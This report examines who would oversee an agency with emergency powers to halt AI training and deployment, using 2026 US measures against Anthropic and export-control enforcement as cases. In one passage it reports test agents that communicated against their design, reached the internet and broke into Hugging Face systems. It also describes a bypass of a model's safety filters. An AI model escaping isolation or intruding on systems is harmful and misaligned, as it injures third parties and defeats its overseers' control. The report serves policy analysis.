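# Who oversees an AI enforcement agency with emergency powers over compute and deployment

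## What emergency powers over AI would be, and the ways to hold their users to account

An emergency power over artificial intelligence (AI) is legal authority to order a company to stop building or running an AI system immediately, before any hearing or court ruling. The order could halt a training run, the computation that builds a model from data, often over weeks or months on one large cluster of chips. It could end a deployment by withdrawing a finished model from its users, inside or outside the company. It could also close a data centre or take chips out of use. Licensing, by contrast, requires approval in advance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses schemes, modelled on American aviation, drug and nuclear regulation, in which a developer needs approval before it trains a model, releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or lets customers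 connect to it. An emergency order is for cases where no approval was required, or where the regulator approved something it should not have.

Several governments are considering an agency with such powers. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that one US bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. In a blog post of 23 November 2026, *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI counted three proposals in California and Congress that bear on emergency shutdowns, none of them yet law. Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and what would justify it. Even if those questions were settled, someone would still have to oversee the agency.

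### What an order could stop, and how fast

Most of the targets are physical things that a government can control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute (the chips, data centres and processing time used to train and run models) is easier to control than data or algorithms. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so the site is hard to hide. It is also much easier to keep people from using a chip than an algorithm. Computing power is easy to measure, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. An agency that wants to end a training run therefore needs to reach only the developer, or the cloud or data-centre company whose machines the developer rents.

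A model already in use is harder to stop, especially when it works as an agent, with tools that let it act by itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent, and a halt at any one of them leaves something undone.

| Where the halt falls | Who usually controls it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Other programs may still carry out instructions already issued |
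| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The agent may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That company, or a cloud operator | Someone can restart the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model developer | The agent's program keeps going, with requests already sent |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not what the chips then run |
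| The electricity | Utility or data centre | Outside effects remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

None of the six powers can recall a message or reverse a payment. When the agency gives an order to one company, it may also need to give matching orders to others, and it would have to confirm that each had complied.

Chips might one day make shutdowns simpler. Sastry and colleagues described processors with a digital licence that a regulator would renew periodically. If the licence lapsed, the chip would slow down or stop. They called the idea speculative and warned that an attacker, or an AI system acting against its owners' wishes, could misuse the off switch. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concluded that plans for a halt need substantial control over compute, and that most rely on technology at a low level of readiness. For now, an agency has to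 order the operator to switch the machines off, or send people to the building to do it.

The argument for acting within hours is that AI agents can quickly do things nobody can undo. In July 2026, by Perez's account, some 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI test found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. An order to a developer also comes too late once a model's weights are public, because running the model takes far less computing power than training it. But if a training run still has two months to go, there is usually time to hear the company first, unless the unfinished model is already acting on the outside world.

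Regulators in other industries routinely act before they have all the facts. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 with immediate effect, on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. It was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so; China had acted two days earlier. Perez notes that agencies hold comparable powers in almost every regulated field and courts review such orders only afterwards.

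### Two ways to get it wrong

An agency can stop something harmless (a wrongful stop) or fail to stop something dangerous (a missed stop). Perez illustrates both errors with an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of one in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside him, and he died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and a sudden halt can injure riders. Passenger alarms on trains have the same problem. One British operator counted 219 malicious uses in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

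No threshold prevents both wrongful stops and missed ones. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through. An overseer can look for each error separately, because they come to light in different ways. A company that loses its product to a wrongful stop knows at once, and a large AI company can afford to sue. When the agency misses a stop, the company has no complaint, the people at risk may not know about the danger, and courts, as Perez observes, depend on a claimant coming forward. Judicial review of orders will therefore catch wrongful stops and mostly overlook missed ones. It could even lead to more missed stops, because officials who expect a lawsuit after every order, but none if they wait, have a reason to wait.

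Failures to order a stop therefore need their own review. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor record its decisions not to act, and that someone review them. Their example is Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had expressed concern about the bank for years and used many of its broad powers, but never the strongest. FINMA said afterwards that its powers also needed strengthening, so reluctance to act may not be the whole explanation.

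Perez also tried to measure how often harmful AI goes unstopped. Two language models coded some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and Perez settled contested cases. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, about 80%, nobody halted the system while it was doing harm. In 340 of those cases, someone had an available means of stopping it and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. For autonomous agents, however, most of the gaps were technical (30 of 35).

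These figures make missed stops look common, but they cannot show that missed stops outnumber wrongful ones. The database collects harms from AI, so it would not normally include cases where a harmless system was shut down. The count of legal gaps also depends on a coding rule that classified deepfakes and similar content as legal.

### A power to warn and a power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control excludes anyone who can only audit, publish or recommend. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI made a matching commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the step but class it as a power to warn. They compare it with bank supervision, in which the supervisor does not depend on the bank for its pay, follows known steps from asking questions to issuing orders, and can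 ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They want a contract that lets an outsider stop the start of a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated capability, and the operation of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

Some new laws require warnings about AI incidents but provide no procedure for stopping the danger. California and New York both require developers to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Perez found that neither statute specifies what the authority receiving the report should do with it.

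The same distinction applies to those who oversee the agency. A court can suspend or cancel an order, while an inspector general can only expose a bad one. An inspector general is an official inside a US department who audits and investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress.

### The available checks

**Prior consent** means that a second body, such as a judge or another agency, must agree before the order takes effect. It is the only check that can prevent a wrongful stop altogether. Under American workplace-safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger may warn the employer and the workers, but only a court can order the halt. Requiring consent delays the order, and the second body can block one that is necessary. Sastry and colleagues saw a similar difficulty in a proposal to let large training runs start only after several parties had signed off. Such a rule spreads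 power out but also gives a great deal of power to each party with a veto.

A judge who gives consent in a hurry often does so *ex parte*, meaning after hearing only one side. For example, the judge might approve the closure of a data centre at midnight, on the agency's evidence and without the company's knowledge.

**Court review** after the event, or judicial review, asks whether the order was lawful. Three further terms largely settle what it is worth to the company:

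- A *stay* suspends an order while a challenge to it is under way. If an agency withdraws a model on Monday and a court lets it back online on Thursday until the case is over, the court has granted a stay.
- The *standard of review* is how closely the court looks. Under the deferential "arbitrary and capricious" standard, a judge who would not have ordered the shutdown must still uphold it if the agency reasoned properly and had support for its view.
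- *Closed evidence* is material that the judge may see and the company may not, for example an intelligence report on how hackers got past a model's safeguards.

Even a quick hearing may do little for the company if the court grants no stay, defers to the agency and reads the main evidence in private. If the company wins, it will still have lost customers in the weeks before the ruling.

**Expiry dates** require the agency to justify an order again or let it lapse. The US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue an order that takes effect without prior court approval, for up to sixty days, when going to court first is impracticable. Perez proposes a short limit for AI orders, with renewal only on fresh proof of necessity. Each order would state its reasons, the conditions for restarting, and who certifies that the company has met them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow only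 an independent body to extend an emergency stop. However, a danger may outlast the statutory limit. The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date, and the aircraft stayed grounded for twenty months, until the regulator had specified the repairs.

An **inspector general** is better suited than a court to reviewing cases where the agency should have ordered a stop but didn't, because an investigation needs no claimant and can cover warnings that officials set aside. The inspector general can also use secret files. But the investigation comes after the failure, and its findings aren't binding.

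**Reports to the legislature** can show patterns that no single case reveals, such as how many orders the agency issued and how many it let lapse. Legislators can respond by changing the agency's powers or budget, though rarely in time to help the company concerned. **Publication** lets everyone else judge the agency's decisions, but a full account of why a model was dangerous may also explain how to misuse it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a workable rule under which officials may classify the content of a decision record but never its existence.

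**Compensation** for wrongful orders gives the agency a reason to be careful. But the sums owed to very large companies could be big enough to deter officials from issuing necessary orders too.

### How little law exists

Proposals to build such checks into AI controls go back at least to February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues worried that central authority over compute would invite regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. They recommended that any controls include safeguards, written into statute where possible, including inspectors general inside the regulator, judicial review, whistleblower protection and public reports. They did not specify how quickly a court should rule or how it should treat secret evidence.

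Legislatures have since done little about stopping AI, with or without safeguards. Perez examined forty instruments, from statutes and treaties to technical standards and companies' own policies, and asked of each what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Perez included only instruments whose core task was to govern AI, and counted one as containing a binding stop requirement only if it empowered an authority to order the interruption of a system or service, or obliged someone to carry out an interruption or make one possible.

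Seven of the forty met that test: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The Californian act, which concerns labelling, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has removed the system's ability to mark its output as AI-made. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law apply to a system already in operation, and in the EU private companies are responsible for stopping it. One binding provision, Article 93 of the EU act, applies to the general-purpose models on which such systems are built. No instrument in force covers the chips, the servers or the power supply.

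Perez also found gaps in how the instruments handle evidence and knowledge. A company that uses a high-risk system in the EU must suspend its use when the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, but it judges that largely from the provider's instructions. Almost everywhere, the facts that would justify a stop come from the firm that would be stopped. An overseer would face the same problem, since a judge or inspector general reviewing an order needs a source of technical knowledge besides the company and the agency.

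Perez says the list of forty is probably incomplete even by its own criterion. Thirteen of the entries are American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would change the result from seven in forty to seven in twenty-eight. The survey also leaves out general laws that a government can use against an AI company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from before 2025, reviewed the American ones, including export controls and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It concluded that they could support parts of an oversight regime, but that a full one would almost certainly need new legislation. No such legislation was in place in June 2026, when the US government used an export-control directive to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's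 models.

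## Two US measures against Anthropic in 2026

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which made it useful to defenders and dangerous if misused. According to Perez, Anthropic gave Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable had filters that passed requests touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June 2026. By then the company was in court against the Pentagon, which in March had designated it a risk to the military's supply chain.

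### The order of 12 June

The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, told it about a way to bypass Fable's filters. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, as Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

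Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and described its terms that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios story that Perez cites. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

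The public knew the order's terms only from Anthropic for four days, until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. On 26 June the *New York Times* reported that the government had loosened the restrictions on Mythos, and on 30 June, eighteen days after the order, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) that Anthropic had promised in exchange to look for and fix security weaknesses, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. The company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

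### The is-informed letter

An is-informed letter privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at Commerce, can send one without the public consultation required for a new rule, and the requirement takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment to control sales to particular Chinese customers, and often follows them with public restrictions. The June letter applied to foreign nationals everywhere, and to a product that had not needed an export licence before. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of the export laws.

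The letter formally required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access. Anthropic had no licence that evening, so it had to refuse them access. Commerce had no statute that let it recall an AI model, but it achieved a recall through the licence requirement.

The letter rested on two provisions. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, examined them after Bloomberg published the letter's text. One provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so people from countries outside that group, such as Canada, also lost access. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

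The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), permits interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That description fits a new AI model much better. But the provision is part of an export statute, so the order's legality still depended on whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export.

### Whether access is an export

Sending a model's weights abroad would be the clearest case, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. Fable users never receive the weights. They send questions over the internet to Anthropic's servers, which run the model and send back answers.

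Commerce used the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. According to the Harvard essay, treating the answer to a prompt as such a release is a considerable stretch. The Bureau explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

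Commerce would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a massive number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities that way, access begins to look like a transfer. Anthropic weakened its own position here by often warning that Chinese laboratories were doing this. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. By that reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation does not make access a release either.

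Rozenshtein also suggested that a dangerous answer from Fable might itself be an export, because export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. The user plainly receives that answer. But the published letter named the two models, not a category of output. Even on this theory, Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to catch the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

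Congress's behaviour also weakens Commerce's case. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that existing law did not cover remote use, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about what the law covers. A Biden-era rule had put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions powers extend to some cloud services, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

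Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, judged the legal backing novel and uncertain. This later judgment deserves more weight because the letter made claims about whole models that the more promising theory could not support. Both agree that the case is strongest for foreign employees who work directly with the weights. An order limited to those employees would have left Fable online, but Rozenshtein pointed out that it might have shut out some of the researchers needed to repair Fable.

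### Two accounts of the danger

Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, that Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety, and that the government turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the weakness and said it had damaged the government's trust. According to another report, officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Hoefer cautioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that this report had a single source, and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

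Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. Testers including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a method that defeated them broadly. The company had said on release that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer. It planned to make bypasses narrow or expensive and to catch misuse through monitoring, for which it kept customers' data for 30 days. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, a power its chief executive had called for days earlier, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

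The dispute was partly over which test to apply. Under what Hoefer calls an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary could already do. Under a capability-based approach, the government can restrict a model for having a sensitive capability, even if adversaries could get that capability elsewhere. Anthropic based its argument on the incremental-risk approach. Hoefer thinks the capability-based approach is stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But nearly every leading model has some capability that officials could call sensitive. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, which is hard to reconcile with an even-handed use of the capability-based test.

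Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also added to suspicions about the motive by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Neither fact shows that the order was a punishment. Officials may simply have had a demonstrated bypass for one model and none for the others.

Anthropic repaired the weakness with a new filter within three weeks, so the administration's demand for a fix was feasible. But a successful repair is little evidence of how dangerous the weakness was. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and outsiders had less. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, already tests leading models before release, but Hoefer observes that no published standard specifies which test results lead to which restrictions.

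### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company and Anthropic customer, brought the court challenge on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, eleven days after the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable and called the model integral to its platform. It asked the judge to cancel the order and, according to The Next Web (2026), signalled that it would also seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing the order while the case was pending.

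Export law exempts most of Commerce's decisions from ordinary court review. In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, Legion argued that Commerce had acted entirely outside both the export statute and the emergency-powers statute. It also argued that remote use of a model is not a release of technology, and that Fable's answers are informational materials that the government may not restrict.

Commerce lifted the order a week later, before any reported ruling, and the outcome of the suit is unclear. Anthropic had less reason to sue than its customer did, because it needed the department's agreement to get its product back and was already negotiating for that agreement.

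### A request instead of an order

In the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to hold back its GPT-5.6 model over cybersecurity concerns. By Perez's account, OpenAI complied under protest. The *Guardian* reported the staggered release on 26 June and the full one on 9 July. The government's leverage came from voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026.

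A request of this kind gives a court no order to cancel, no legal basis to test and no stated reasons to examine, and the company can be said to have agreed. Yet a developer that had just watched a competitor lose its best product in one evening had good reason to agree. Legislators could tightly regulate emergency orders and still leave officials free to get the same result by telephone. Such rules might even encourage officials to phone instead, to avoid the review that a formal order would bring.

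President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, which deals with advanced AI, about a week before the Commerce letter. The order recognises the risks from leading models and AI agents, but does not specify who may order a model withdrawn. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing new models. The only hard enforcement provision Perez found concerns crimes already committed. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers.

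The executive order therefore did not authorise the Commerce letter. It did not forbid the letter either, because declining to create a power in one section does not remove powers under older statutes. But a developer that read the order in early June would have expected no licence requirement for a new model, and a week later Commerce imposed one on one developer.

### The Pentagon's designation

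The earlier measure arose from a dispute over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th.

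The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Within hours, some agencies were blocking Claude. A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth posted that he was directing the designation and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination came on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice the next day. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

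The measures involved two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law on government supply chain security, which Yale Journal on Regulation describes as rarely used. Challenges under the second statute go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts.

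Section 3252 requires several checks before the order takes effect. The secretary must consult officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which of these measures the department considered. No one outside the Pentagon has to consent. The Pentagon's own rules also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. In Anthropic's case, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, provided the assessment while he was also negotiating the contract. The four-page assessment was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, so people inside the Pentagon already knew what he wanted. Six congressional committees received identical letters that did not discuss alternatives, and none asked for more.

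### From the first suit to the appeal ruling

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* covers the Washington appeal. Judge Rita Lin issued the first judicial decision 27 days after the announcements and 17 days after Anthropic sued.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since 27 February |
|---|---|---|
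| 9 March | Anthropic files in both courts | 10 |
| 26 March | Lin blocks the measures while the case continues | 27 |
| 2 April | Government appeals against Lin's order | 34 |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit refuses a stay but speeds up the case | 40 |
| 19 May | D.C. Circuit hears argument | 81 |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims | 181 |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 | 210 |
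| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 228 |

Lin had put her March order on hold for a week to give the government time to appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). The government appealed but never asked for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

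The lawsuits narrowed the measures before any judge ruled. Hegseth's post had barred military contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. In the San Francisco case, the Justice Department said contractors could keep using Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the wider ban. In the meantime, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner had switched to a competitor for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

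The two courts weighed the interim harm differently. The D.C. Circuit (2026) refused a stay on 8 April without deciding the merits. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, since the company could not recover its losses even if it won, but it gave more weight to the military's interest in choosing its own AI supplier during an active conflict. Under this reasoning, a company bears the losses from a wrongful order itself, and the lack of compensation is not enough to get the order suspended.

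The exclusion under section 4713 therefore stayed in force until the ruling on 25 September. The court had agreed to expedite the case, but it ruled about three weeks after the Pentagon's 180 days for removing Claude would have run out.

### Retaliation

Anthropic claimed that the government was punishing it for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Lin applied a standard test, under which the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech.

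The officials had supplied much of the evidence themselves. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". In his memorandum, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had rejected the contract terms without going public. Lin found otherwise. The same restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also treated Anthropic as essential to national security when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, days before he declared the company a danger.

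Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures were unlawful retaliation, that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first, and that the designation under section 3252 was arbitrary and capricious. She wrote that even with maximum deference, the court could not uphold a decision with no articulable reason to suspect sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

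The D.C. Circuit was less receptive to Anthropic. In April it described the company's interests as mainly financial and found no sign that it had been frightened into silence. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September. They held that Hegseth had broken neither the supply-chain act nor the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the military considered authorised, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain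 risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Differences between the statutes explain some of the conflict between the courts. The rest is over whether distrust of a supplier is itself a security risk. Lin reasoned that many suppliers could slip something harmful into an update, and that only its public disagreement set Anthropic apart. The majority in Washington accepted that a supplier with strong views about how the military uses its product might act on them. Thayer similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

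Distrust is a reasonable ground for ending a contract but a much weaker one for using an emergency power, because an agency can come to distrust any company that argues with it. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, when the full court had not yet decided whether to take the case, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would.

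### Secret evidence that was not secret

The Pentagon at first withheld its reasons from Anthropic. According to the brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington, the company received the full determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. Section 3252 allows the department to limit what it discloses, and the government argued that this satisfied the company's right to a fair process.

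The government filed its entire record on the public docket, so Lin did not have to decide how a court should handle closed evidence. She found nothing to suggest that sensitive information had prevented the government from telling Anthropic its reasons beforehand. Earlier rulings on groups the government lists as terrorist organisations require it to disclose at least the unclassified material and accept a written reply, unless it can show a particular need for haste. Lin saw no reason to give an American software company less protection than those groups.

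The government's main reason did not hold up once it was public. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two Anthropic executives stated under oath that the company cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the department tests and approves each new version before it is installed. The government did not contradict them, and instead cited the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. A phone call to the company might have cleared up the original mistake.

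Still, Lin learned how the technology works mainly from the company under suspicion. That did no harm here, because the Pentagon runs the systems and could have corrected a false statement. An agency that had never operated the model would find it harder to correct one. The D.C. Circuit also relied on the parties and ordered both to explain whether and how Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery.

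### The order that no court reviewed

Anthropic lost government business because of the Pentagon's measures and risked losing much more, but Claude stayed on sale to everyone else. Two courts reviewed the measures, in hundreds of days of litigation that produced a public record and a dissent. The Commerce order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's estimate, and Commerce lifted it before any reported court ruling. The order's legal theory and the claim that the bypass was dangerous remain untested, and Commerce can send another such letter at any time.

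Lifting an order usually ends a lawsuit that asks a court to cancel it, unless the government might do the same thing again. Lin relied on that exception against the Pentagon, which was still defending its measures and refused to promise not to repeat them. A customer such as Legion could try the same argument, but it would be asking a judge to rule on a model that was already back online.

A court moving as quickly as Lin did in March would not have solved the problem. If Anthropic had sued over the Commerce letter on the evening it arrived, such a court would have issued an injunction on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the controls. With the same one-week pause for an appeal, the injunction would have taken effect on 6 July, five days after Fable returned.

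## How US export controls are enforced, and who checks the enforcers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the letter that took Fable offline. It comes closer than any other American agency to policing AI chips. It has armed agents and can seize hardware, and it can cut a company off from American goods without a hearing. Its rules for these cutoffs cover orders going back to 1985, so there is a long record of how such a power works once it becomes routine.

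### Agents, checks and penalties

The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls lets the Bureau's agents carry firearms, make arrests, demand records and run undercover operations, if necessary through companies set up for the purpose. They can also search, detain and seize goods subject to export controls, such as smuggled processors. Someone who ignores a subpoena gets a court hearing before a judge enforces it. The section does not mention halting a training run on chips that an American company lawfully owns and keeps in the United States.

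Much of the routine work consists of end-use checks. An officer visits a foreign buyer before the goods ship to confirm that the buyer is genuine, or afterward to confirm that the goods are there and in proper use. If the officer finds problems, the Bureau should put the buyer on a watch list, and signs of a violation should lead to an investigation. The Bureau also maintains the Entity List of foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. It added 143 names in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

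In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments from South Korea. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows. The dispute was over how to classify machines partly built in the United States and finished in Korea. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the Bureau had interpreted its own rules correctly.

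The enforcement staff is small for this work. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau, told a House committee on 14 July that its enforcement arm had 299 positions and $122 million (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked for 669 positions and $301 million for fiscal year 2027, and for 65 enforcement officials overseas instead of 25. The Bureau as a whole has $235 million for 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. A Senate report in December 2024 counted just 11 export control officers worldwide, according to Fortune (2024).

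*Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. This is an awkward way to justify a safety agency, though it may persuade a budget committee, because the largest fines often come from big, solvent companies that made a legal mistake, while the most dangerous case may involve a smuggler with no money to collect.

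### The temporary denial order

The Bureau's nearest equivalent to an emergency stop is the temporary denial order. It bars the person or company it names from dealing in American exports, and it takes effect before that party can respond. The eCFR's *Temporary denials* sets out the procedure.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First order | Assistant secretary for export enforcement, *ex parte*, at the staff's request | Lasts up to 180 days |
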